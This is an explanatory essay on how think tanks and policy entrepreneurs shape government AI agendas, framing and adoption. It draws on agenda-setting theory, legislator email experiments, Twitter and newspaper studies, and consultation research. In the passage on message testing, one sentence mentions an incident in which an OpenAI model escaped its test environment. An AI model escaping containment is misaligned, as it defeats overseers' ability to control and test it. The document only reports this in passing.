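# How think tanks and policy entrepreneurs shape government adoption of AI

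## Think tanks, policy entrepreneurs and how issues reach a government's agenda

Think tanks are organisations that produce policy research and advice in order to influence government decisions. Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups that invest time, reputation or money to get government to adopt a particular policy idea. Both now work on artificial intelligence (AI), a field in which many governments rely on outside expertise. The question here is how much they influence which AI problems the state takes up, what its plans contain, which systems public services use, and how much weight it gives to preventing harm. "State" means government at any level, from a city council or a US state legislature to a national ministry.

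Decades before AI became a policy issue, political scientists were studying how outsiders' ideas become government policy, mostly in fields like health, transport and the environment. They disagree about where a think tank's power comes from, and the theory one accepts affects how one interprets every AI case.

### What counts as a think tank

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of a think tank. Pautz (2020), in *Think Tanks and Policy-Making*, sorts the definitions into three groups. Kent Weaver and James McGann define a think tank by its form: a non-governmental, non-profit research organisation with substantial autonomy from government, firms, interest groups and parties. Other scholars define think tanks by what they do. Carola Westermeier, for instance, treats the Bank for International Settlements as a think tank because, after the 2008 financial crisis, it produced proposals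 for bank supervision and persuaded the relevant people to support them. A third group of scholars sees think tanks as intermediaries between academia, politics, business and the media that draw their standing from all four.

The number of think tanks depends on the definition used. McGann's index listed just under 8,000 in 2017/18. In *State of the Sector Report 2025*, Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán (2025) describe a directory of a little over 3,800, which they consider incomplete. The directory includes any organisation that does research and uses evidence-informed arguments to inform or influence policy. About two-thirds of the entries they analysed are non-profits and 16% are university institutes. Another 13% are government bodies or for-profit companies, which would clearly fail Weaver and McGann's test.

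Four kinds of organisation are worth distinguishing in AI policy. Research institutes, such as the Brookings Institution in Washington, stress objectivity and publish long studies; Weaver called them "universities without students". Partisan institutes, such as the conservative Heritage Foundation, start from a political position and try to get it into law. Advisers to governments work directly for the officials they hope to influence, on contract or through staff placed alongside them. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), based in London, does this and also publishes its own policy papers. Advocacy groups campaign for a cause and may do little research, so most definitions of a think tank exclude them, but they can still be policy entrepreneurs.

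Real organisations fall into more than one of these categories. Pautz warns that some groups use the think tank label to make their lobbying look impartial, and that sorting institutes into "neutral" and "ideological" hides the value judgements in all policy research. Pautz also cites research suggesting that think tanks use the language of objectivity in public and talk more openly about values with decision-makers in private.

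"Policy entrepreneur" is a role that almost anyone can fill, including a minister's adviser, an investor, a civil servant or a professor on leave. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, trace the term's popularity to the US political scientist John Kingdon and his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon had individuals in mind, while Pautz applies the term to whole think tanks. Åsa Knaggård has since added the "problem broker", who tries to convince officials that something is a public problem without promoting a remedy. This distinction is useful in AI policy, where some groups mainly raise alarms and others mainly promote solutions.

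### Attention, choice, publication and use

An agenda is the list of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time. Getting onto it is an achievement, but it's an early one, and claims about influence often run together four different things:

- **Attention.** Officials start to treat an AI issue as worth their time. They hold a hearing, order a review or put it in a speech.
- **Choice.** A government picks one option over its competitors and commits to it formally, through a law, a budget line or an executive order.
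- **Publication of a strategy.** A government sets out its aims and measures for AI in a document. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and the US AI Action Plan, both from 2025, are examples. Such a plan may record real choices, and it may also contain promises that nobody has funded.
- **Use.** Public bodies buy or build AI systems, and their staff use them routinely.

A hospital can buy an AI system before its country has an AI strategy, and a government can publish a strategy without changing anything in its hospitals. The term "adoption" can be confusing because policy scholars use it for the formal choice of a policy, while people who work on technology in government use it for the purchase and use of a system.

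In the Brookings report *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) distinguishes agenda setting and policy adoption from implementation and notes the frequent gap between the policy a government adopts and the results it gets. Signé also reviews work that divides the early stages further. Nicole Herweg and colleagues argue that an idea has to get through two windows, one that produces a proposal and another in which politicians bargain over whether to pass it. In a 2024 revision, Øvald argues that the first window produces only a commitment, which different people, skilled at building coalitions, then have to turn into a decision. Many AI strategies resemble commitments in this sense, so a think tank that gets its paragraph into one has made some progress, but perhaps not much.

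According to Pautz, most of the literature finds that think tanks matter "upstream", when people are defining problems and promoting solutions, and much less in carrying policies out.

### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known theory of how issues reach the agenda is Kingdon's multiple streams framework, which grew out of a 1972 paper on organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In their "garbage can" model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for choice move separately, and solutions often circulate before anyone has a problem for them to solve. This differs from the simpler account in which an organisation notices a problem, looks for answers and picks the best one. Kingdon applied the model to the US federal government and reduced it to three streams (problems, policies and politics) that run largely independently and only sometimes meet.

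Kingdon researched health and transport policy, and the deregulation of US airlines illustrates his model. From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), controlled the fares and routes of airlines flying between states. In 1978 Congress passed a law that phased out those controls and then the agency. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Bailey, who was a CAB commissioner during the reform, gives economists a good deal of the credit for it.

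**Problems.** Air fares had been high for decades. In Kingdon's terms this was a condition, which becomes a problem only when people believe that government should do something about it. Statistics, accidents and complaints about existing programmes can all have that effect. In this case the main cause was the economy. Inflation and unemployment were both high, wage and price controls had failed, and rules that kept prices up began to look like something Congress could fix.

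**Solutions.** The case for deregulating airlines predated the problem it was meant to solve. In 1962 Richard Caves found no economies of scale in running an airline system, and so no evidence that Washington needed to limit entry. Michael Levine in 1965 and William Jordan in 1970 studied flights within California, which largely escaped federal control, and found fares about half those of CAB-regulated airlines. George Douglas and James Miller explained the difference in a 1974 book published by Brookings. Airlines that could not compete on price competed by flying more often, with planes little more than half full. Kingdon called this slow circulation of ideas "softening up". In the excerpts from his book that make up the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, specialists try ideas out on each other at lunches, in papers and at hearings, often for years, and only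 some ideas survive.

**Politics.** This stream includes elections, changes of government, interest groups and the public mood. Presidents Ford and Carter, a Republican and a Democrat, both backed reform. The big airlines and their unions opposed it, airport operators wanted to protect their long-term leases, and small towns feared losing subsidised flights. Altshuler says in *The politics of deregulation* that as late as 1975 the proposal seemed "an academic idea without a political constituency".

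A policy window is a short period when someone can join the three streams and a proposal has a real chance. Bailey dates the window for airline deregulation to hearings that Senator Edward Kennedy held in 1975. The hearings compared fares on two routes that carried similar numbers of people. A 338-mile flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles cost $18.75 on an airline outside CAB control, while a 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. Weather did not explain the gap. Both airlines flew the same model of aircraft, but the Californian airline fitted 158 seats and filled 60% of them, while American Airlines fitted 121 and filled 55%. That gave the Californian airline roughly 40% more passengers per flight. The airlines' trade association was asked for its own study and could explain only about $6 of the $20 to $30 difference on most routes.

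Stephen Breyer, then on leave from Harvard Law School and later a Supreme Court justice, was the policy entrepreneur who assembled the evidence for those hearings. He took a remedy that economists had been refining for over a decade, linked it to a grievance any air traveller could understand, and gave an ambitious senator a reason to champion it. Kingdon calls this coupling. Alfred Kahn, an economist who joined the CAB in 1977, then used the agency's existing powers to allow discount fares, partly so that Congress could see deregulation working before it voted.

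Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, concludes from the framework that a solution has to be ready before attention arrives, because attention moves on before anyone can design one from scratch. That favours think tanks, whose main product is ready-made proposals for people short of time. But the 1978 law came sixteen years after Caves's study. Pautz doubts that many think tanks have the money to keep softening up a field for that long, though politicians' growing demand for fast policy may suit them.

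Ideas got both passenger and cargo airline deregulation onto the agenda, and organised interests seem to have had a lot to do with how quickly the reforms passed. Political scientists had expected regulators, regulated companies and members of Congress to protect each other indefinitely, an arrangement they called an "iron triangle". *The Politics of Deregulation* (Derthick and Quirk, 1985) examines why large changes went through anyway, in several industries within five years. The case against regulation was much the same for air cargo as for passenger flights, but the four publicly traded cargo airlines wanted cargo reform and the passenger airlines kept quiet about it. Cargo deregulation became law about seventeen months after the CAB proposed it, and almost a year before the passenger law. The essay *What caused airline deregulation* similarly concludes that explanations based on ideas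 and on economic incentives don't exclude each other.

### Two rival accounts of think tank power

Most policies barely change for long periods, which Kingdon's framework explains poorly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, from the early 1990s, attributes this stability to "policy monopolies", in which a small set of people controls both how everyone understands an issue and which institution decides it. Change comes in bursts, when outsiders redefine the issue or take it to a different institution, a tactic Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the theory is attractive because it explains both stability and sudden change, while most models explain only one. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) fits the theory well. It admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1976, and its hold broke once a Senate hearing turned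 a technical question about routes into a consumer question about prices.

On this account, an outside think tank has almost no power in most years and a great deal in a few. An inside think tank has steady but less visible power, because it supplies reasons for keeping existing policies. Pautz describes research on European think tank networks that did this for austerity after 2008, helping to protect it from widespread criticism. An evaluator who picks an ordinary year will conclude that outside think tanks don't matter, which is one reason influence is so hard to measure.

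In Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's advocacy coalition framework, each policy field contains a few coalitions of legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who work together for a decade or more because they share beliefs. These beliefs have three layers. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as how far to trust markets. Policy core beliefs apply those values to the field and hold the coalition together. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as which agency should run a programme, and people give these up most easily. Major policy change usually requires an outside shock, such as a new government or an economic crisis, or years of slow learning.

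In this theory, a think tank's power comes mostly from the power of its side. Its reports give allies arguments and sometimes change the details of a policy, but they rarely persuade opponents. Some of the evidence in Pautz supports this, including research finding that think tanks mainly reassure elites that their existing views are right. Before the 2010 UK election, think tanks proposed spending cuts so radical that the Conservative Party's own plans looked moderate, which helped the party but changed few minds. Airline deregulation fits the theory less well, because a liberal Democrat and a Republican president both came to support an idea that had seemed to have no constituency shortly before.

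Suppose an AI institute has a draft policy ready, its former staff advise a new minister, and the minister adopts the draft. Kingdon would see a policy entrepreneur using a policy window, Baumgartner and Jones would see an outsider gaining access to the place where decisions are made, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would see a coalition taking office with its existing proposals. A single success like this is consistent with all three explanations. Failures would be more useful evidence, particularly good proposals that the right official received at the right time but didn't adopt, but institutes seldom publicize those.

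### Explaining after the fact

Critics usually complain that the streams model explains change after the event much better than it predicts it. Once a law has passed, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a solution, a favourable mood and somebody who pushed for the law. If the airline bill had died in committee, few people would now call the 1975 hearings a window. The concepts are also loose. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) note that it isn't clear in advance who the actors in each stream are or how they interact. Cairney, who likes the framework, says that most scholars apply it superficially.

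Think tanks also complicate Kingdon's view that the three streams are largely independent. Pautz finds think tanks at work in all three, framing problems, writing solutions and reading the political mood. Signé cites a 2025 argument by Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology companies go further, acting as "super policy entrepreneurs" who can line up the streams themselves without waiting for a window. If that is right, the luck in Kingdon's account matters less for richer actors.

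Defenders have responded by trying to make the theory testable. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe an international effort to agree on shared hypotheses and test them systematically, including outside the United States. Researchers have since applied the framework in dozens of countries, and to AI policy in the Gulf states. But DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found, by their own count, that much of the literature cites the framework without applying it. Of 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, only 334, fewer than one in ten, had abstracts that mentioned applying it. The yearly number of applications tripled over the period, from 19 to 59, although these are usually case studies of past events.

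The better reply is to commit to indicators in advance. Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden events such as accidents or scandals that draw official attention to a problem. He makes a claim that could turn out false: a disaster is more likely to open a window where organised groups are ready to use it. Signé also describes a set of measures by Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis, which cover sudden shifts in social statistics, the proposal's feasibility and cost, its fit with the public mood, and the strength of organised opposition. Someone could have scored airline deregulation on these measures in early 1975. The remedy was cheap and already working in California and Texas, but the major airlines, their unions, airport operators and small towns all opposed it. The scorer would have rated deregulation as ready for use, but would probably have underestimated its chances.

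## How AI is framed for policymakers, and which frames get a response

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some aspects and so favours some solutions. Senator Kennedy's 1975 hearings, for instance, shifted the framing of airline regulation from routes to prices. People who accept a description of a problem usually also accept a view of who understands it and what would count as fixing it.

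An Idaho bill on AI in the courts passed after its sponsor shifted the argument from racial bias to secrecy. Some American courts use risk assessment software, which scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. In 2019 supporters of the bill argued that this software could be racially biased and that its makers should have to prove it wasn't. According to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), one legislator denied that the bias existed, a defence lawyers' association called cash bail the greater injustice, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor had by then started to talk about secrecy instead, because nobody outside could see how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant. Supporters dropped the requirement to prove the absence of bias and kept a rule opening the tools' documents, including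 trade secrets, to public inspection. The legislature passed that version unanimously.

The new frame won opponents over partly because it came with smaller demands. It also suited the American Bail Coalition, a trade body for bail insurers that played a central part in drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Think tanks face the same difficulty when choosing a frame, because the one that attracts the most votes may lead to a different law from the one they wanted.

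### Four ways to describe AI

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, writes in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) that innovation, competition and ethics frames dominated the early US debate. A safety frame became prominent later, in the 2020s.

| Frame | Problem | Likely experts | Solutions that seem natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The country may miss out on growth and productivity | Economists, companies, research agencies | Research funding, training, closer ties between universities and industry |
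| Competition | A rival, usually China, may take the lead | Military and security specialists | Faster development, defence investment, fewer rules for developers |
| Ethics | AI may discriminate, invade privacy or make decisions nobody can explain | Academics, civil rights groups, people whom AI has harmed | Audits, disclosure, stricter regulation |
| Safety | Advanced AI may cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | AI researchers, specialists who test models | Government testing, binding rules for the most powerful systems, international limits |

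Schiff links the rise of the safety frame to the founding of the US AI Safety Institute and to a series of international summits. The safety frame shares some concerns with the ethics frame and adds the possibility of human extinction. Schiff lists safety among the subjects of the ethics frame, so studies that use only the three older frames can't show how policymakers respond to safety arguments in particular.

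The frames overlap, and people can use the language of one to advance another. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a doctoral dissertation on US federal AI policy, found that ethical concerns received a good deal of attention, but that much of it was superficial and was absorbed into arguments about innovation and geopolitical rivalry. The competition frame can absorb the innovation frame almost completely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an argument from a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google and Anthropic used the language of international rivalry in their submissions on the US AI Action Plan.

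Governments sometimes change frames openly. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President Vance contrasted the event with an earlier one devoted to AI safety and said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Jacobson and colleagues note that the US government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Some evidence suggests that the frame affects whom legislators want to hear from. In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues asked 129 state legislators to rank seven kinds of adviser on AI. Legislators of both parties put "academic researchers and think tanks", a single category in the survey, second on average for ethical and social questions and third for security and economic competitiveness. Party made a bigger difference than the frame, at least for private companies, which Republicans ranked a standard deviation higher than Democrats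 did.

Committees settle the same question when they choose witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) counts only 21 people who testified at the US Senate's six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had titles such as "Election Deepfakes" and "The Future of Journalism", which made some witnesses more obvious choices than others.

### The state legislator experiment

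In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, also of Purdue, ran the most direct test so far of which messages about AI get policymakers' attention. They worked with a non-partisan AI think tank so that the emails had a real sender and purpose. They emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States and randomly assigned each office one of six versions.

Three kinds of content, each in two frames, made up the six versions:

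- **Narrative.** The email told a story. One was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match.
- **Expert information.** The email gave neutral facts about AI and linked to a fact sheet.
- **Control.** The email gave basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

One frame stressed technological and economic competition, and the other ethical and social implications. Every email also invited the office to a webinar that December on AI for state legislators. The researchers counted an office as engaged if anyone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

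The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that narratives raised engagement by 34% over the control emails and expert information by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethics frame also did as well as the economic one for both parties.

Offices in better-resourced legislatures, with more staff and longer sessions, engaged much more than offices in legislatures that may meet for only a month a year. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most, but emails are least likely to reach them.

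The parity between stories and facts is both good and bad for think tanks. An institute with years of technical research got no more attention by emailing facts than it could have by emailing a well-chosen story about one arrest, and a group with hardly any research could presumably send the same story. The parity between frames is more encouraging for people worried about AI's harms. In this experiment, advocates didn't have to present ethical concerns as a matter of national competitiveness to get legislators' attention, as they often assume they must.

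The 34% rise is relative to the control group, and legislators ignore most emails. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, a 2021 trial of emails about behavioural health, found that 18.7% of about 6,500 state legislators opened the first message and 3.2% clicked on a link. If the AI control emails did about as well, the narratives gained roughly one extra office in every hundred. Still, an extra email costs the sender almost nothing.

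Low click rates also make it harder to detect differences between messages. If the six groups were equal, each had about 1,200 offices, and a 3.2% click rate would mean about 40 clicks per group. With so few clicks, only a fairly large difference between the ethics and competition frames would have stood out from chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the ethics frame can get a response from legislators, but weaker evidence that it works as well as the competition frame.

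The control emails also had only a link to an organisation's website, while the others had a specific story or fact sheet to open. Some of the increase may therefore come from offering any content about AI, which would help explain why two such different kinds of content performed about equally.

### Who leads whom on Twitter

The experiment shows what happens when a think tank approaches a legislator. Schiff (2024) studied the wider question of whether members of Congress pick up AI issues from the public, and in which frames. He collected 4,895,518 tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He then used keyword lists to mark which frames each item contained, and a single tweet could contain several.

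Over the three years, the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half of AI tweets by members of Congress, overtaking the innovation frame. The competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter. Among the hashtag users, the ethics frame rose only from 5 or 6% of tweets to 8%.

To see who influenced whom, Schiff totalled the tweets by week and fitted two kinds of statistical model. The simpler kind, ARIMA, accounts for the trend and momentum in a series, then estimates how far an unusually busy week for one group coincides with a busier week for another. The table gives the results for the public's influence on Congress. A standard deviation is a typical swing in the number of public tweets, and a p-value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

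| Subject of the tweets | Average congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets when public tweets rise by one standard deviation | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had only a slight influence on the public, as a surge of congressional tweets was associated with a rise of less than 3% in public tweets. The second kind of model, vector autoregression, analyzes the public, Congress and the *New York Times* together and tests whether one group's activity in the previous two weeks predicts another's current activity. It produced much the same pattern, and public tweets accounted for about 9 to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI.

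Schiff concludes that the public led Congress's attention to AI in general and as an economic subject, but had no special influence on its attention to AI ethics. The ethics finding was disappointing because many governments and companies had been calling for the public to take part in AI policy on the grounds that ordinary people bear the social risks.

I put less weight on the ethics finding than on the general one. The estimated effect was 13% for ethics and 20% for innovation, and both estimates are based on only about two congressional tweets a week. With so little data, one estimate can easily just reach statistical significance while the other just misses it. Schiff also accepts that the public may have had some influence on ethics.

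Schiff also warns that the results "cannot safely be interpreted causally", because the models leave out other influences. A widely reported accident could make the public and Congress tweet about AI in the same week without either prompting the other.

The "public" here also means people who used the hashtag #AI in the late 2010s, who were probably younger, more male, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. They may have cared more about the technology's prospects than most people, which could explain why they so rarely raised ethics.

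If the hashtag users didn't drive Congress's growing interest in ethics, academics, civil society groups, journalists or think tanks may have. Schiff's dissertation describes the US agenda of those years as mainly expert-driven. Neither work isolates the contribution of think tanks, so they may have had influence, but this evidence doesn't show that they did.

### Newspaper debate in Sweden

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Their search found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. People from industry and academia co-wrote the other four.

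Three researchers divided the articles among themselves and noted whether each one's main argument involved risk. They found no risk argument in 32 articles, short-term risks such as biased facial recognition in 31, and long-term or existential risks in 11. Politicians wrote none of those 11, and 9 of their 14 articles had no risk argument. Computer scientists, the largest group of academic authors, also wrote none of the 11, while one mathematician wrote four. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly because of articles about short-term risks.

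Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, rather than a political one, was leading the Swedish debate. That would be a change in a country where parties have traditionally shaped public opinion. They rightly call the findings preliminary, since the sample is small and they report no measure of how often the three readers would have agreed. Academics may also be overrepresented on opinion pages because editors prefer professors or because politicians can speak in parliament instead. The "academic" category covers research institutes as well as universities, so any think tank writers could have been counted as academics.

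Counting authors also doesn't show whether politicians listened to them. A much larger study suggests that the risk arguments had limited effect, at least on the subject of jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to sort about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were about enabling adoption and investing in it, 21.8% were about regulation and restriction, 20.6% were about training, and 2.3% were about compensation for workers. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity.

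### A click is not a vote

Clicks, tweets and citations of think tank reports measure attention, which may not lead to action. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* describes a small pilot in Canada's Northwest Territories in which researchers emailed 20 policymakers an invitation to sign a public pledge, and included personal stories in some of the emails. Although 35% clicked through to the website, nobody signed.

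*Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. The same information did have an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's own staff. This suggests that legislators discount information from people with an interest in the outcome. Think tanks usually have more credibility than lobbyists but probably less than legislative staff, which may be one reason some of them place their own people in government.

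Members of the public behave similarly. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about AI and jobs that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But none of the statements made people more willing to act, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, and about 3% did.

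### Do the findings hold after ChatGPT?

The tweets date from 2017 to 2019 and the legislator experiment from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since, so the evidence on whether its results still hold is indirect.

Legislators are now more familiar with AI. Jacobson and colleagues count nearly 150 AI bills in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. Langehennig and Roney, in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, have since identified 3,124 among about 1.45 million state bills. The response in the experiment was strongest in states without AI laws, and there must be fewer of those now. An introductory email about AI would probably get less attention today, though offices with bills to vote on may be more interested in specific advice.

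A survey by Jacobson and colleagues partly supports the finding that ethics appeals to both parties. In it, 73% of participating legislators, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the statement that they will be easy to deal with. However, only about 2% of invited legislators took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

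The agreement weakens once the harm and the remedy become specific. A 2019 Illinois law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a block of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had testified for it, and no academics had testified. A year later, the state passed a tougher kind of regulation, restricting facial recognition in schools and policing, with some Republican votes. Six academics had spoken or written in favour of it, and only two industry witnesses had opposed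 it.

Jacobson and colleagues take this to mean that the chance for bipartisan AI laws is shrinking as the parties attach AI to their existing quarrels and companies organise their lobbying better. They studied only bills that became law, so they can't show how often a badly chosen frame caused a bill to fail. More recent reporting is less gloomy. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) describes legislators from both parties in most states who want to regulate AI and curb the data centres that run it. None of the four frames describes the electricity demand of data centres very well.

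### Testing the safety frame

The older studies offer the least evidence on the safety frame. A common objection to this frame is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi tested this on individuals and found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This answers the objection for individuals' worries, but it doesn't settle whether safety crowds out other subjects in a committee's timetable or a funder's budget, since time and money are limited in a way that worry isn't.

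Warning of extinction seems to be a poor way to mobilise the public. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

British parliamentarians seem to have reacted differently. ControlAI, an advocacy group, asks them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs warned the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers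 on the Threat from AI*. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and constituents were also writing to their MPs.

A politician risks more by signing publicly than by clicking, so the signatures are stronger evidence of commitment than anything in the 2021 experiment. They are weaker evidence about the frame's effect, because García Martínez is describing a campaign in which she gave the briefings herself, and no comparison group heard a milder message. The meetings may have mattered more than the word "extinction". Parliamentarians could ask questions and see which colleagues had already signed, whereas survey respondents read a short message alone.

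The two results may conflict less than they seem to if the safety frame works best alongside familiar concerns. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans used dials to rate messages as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that worked with both men and women in both political groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and only then raises future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and Engagious sells advice, but the order fits the CFG result.

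García Martínez also learned that a frowning parliamentarian may not need the danger explained better. One stopped her halfway through a briefing and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do," so she now brings up possible next steps much earlier.

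## How think tank research reaches officials, and how influence is measured

Most of a think tank's job is to advise lawmakers who accept that AI is a problem on what to do about it. Think tanks can give this advice through a published report, a private briefing, testimony at a hearing, a response to a public consultation, the work of an advisory group, or draft text that officials copy. Reports and testimony stay on the public record, but a private briefing may leave only a calendar entry. Most research on influence therefore concerns the routes that leave documents behind.

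### From the institute to the official's desk

Most of the other routes draw on reports, since a witness or briefer is often explaining something their institute has already published. Officials can ask questions in a briefing, but briefings happen in private, which makes them hard to study.

Testimony is public, but a committee usually has to invite it. The *Policy Brief* series from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, includes two examples. Katie Wells, a senior fellow, testified to a House subcommittee on workforce protections, and Alli Finn, who leads partnerships and strategy, testified to a Philadelphia city council committee.

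Anyone can respond to a consultation. When a US federal agency wants to make a rule, the law generally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. They dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, and after further cuts analysed 2,664. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups contained more research and legal sources. This goes against the worry that companies win consultations by sending regulators large amounts of technical material, although companies have other ways to reach a regulator. Many commenters also cited themselves, and a small cluster of organisations made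 over half of the self-citations. A consultation is an easy way for an institute to put its earlier work in front of an agency.

Agencies often cite comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues describe a study in which Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change roughly two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court.

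Advisory groups put outsiders closer to the drafting. Many US states have set up AI committees, and *Regulating AI* (2026) compares 18 of their reports with a catalogue of AI risks. The reports endorsed responsible AI but contained little about how social conditions shape what a system does. Outside experts can also join an agency temporarily. *Working with academics*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for agencies, lists fellowships, sabbaticals and consultancies among the options.

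Ready-made text saves officials the most work. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,539 pages of AI guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. It found that 78% of the documents cited TeachAI, a non-profit that publishes model guidance, and that some states had reproduced its text almost word for word. States also borrowed from each other, mostly from early movers such as Oregon and Washington. The topics a state covered were unrelated to its demographics, its resources or the party in charge. Presumably, a small education department faced with a new technology would rather start from a decent outside draft than write its own from scratch.

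### Inside two groups that join researchers to government

Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Troubling translation* that "translating" findings for policymakers by shortening and simplifying them, as researchers are often advised to do, leaves most of the difficulty unaddressed. They focus on sociotechnical research, which examines the social, cultural and economic conditions around AI systems, and base their argument on two groups that bring researchers and officials together.

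One was the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST, the federal agency for standards and measurement, set up in February 2024. It grew to more than 290 companies and other organisations, plus some state and local governments. Members worked on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and model safety and security. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models could apply, but members had to sign a formal research agreement with NIST. These subjects are mostly technical, so a social scientist studying how benefit claimants cope with automated decisions would have had to fit that work under a heading like "evaluations".

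The other group, Data & Society's Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, has more than 500 members, including scholars and officials from all levels of government. Its members learn from one another, and it matches officials with the experts they need. Because it doesn't have to produce standards, officials can bring it whatever problem they are working on.

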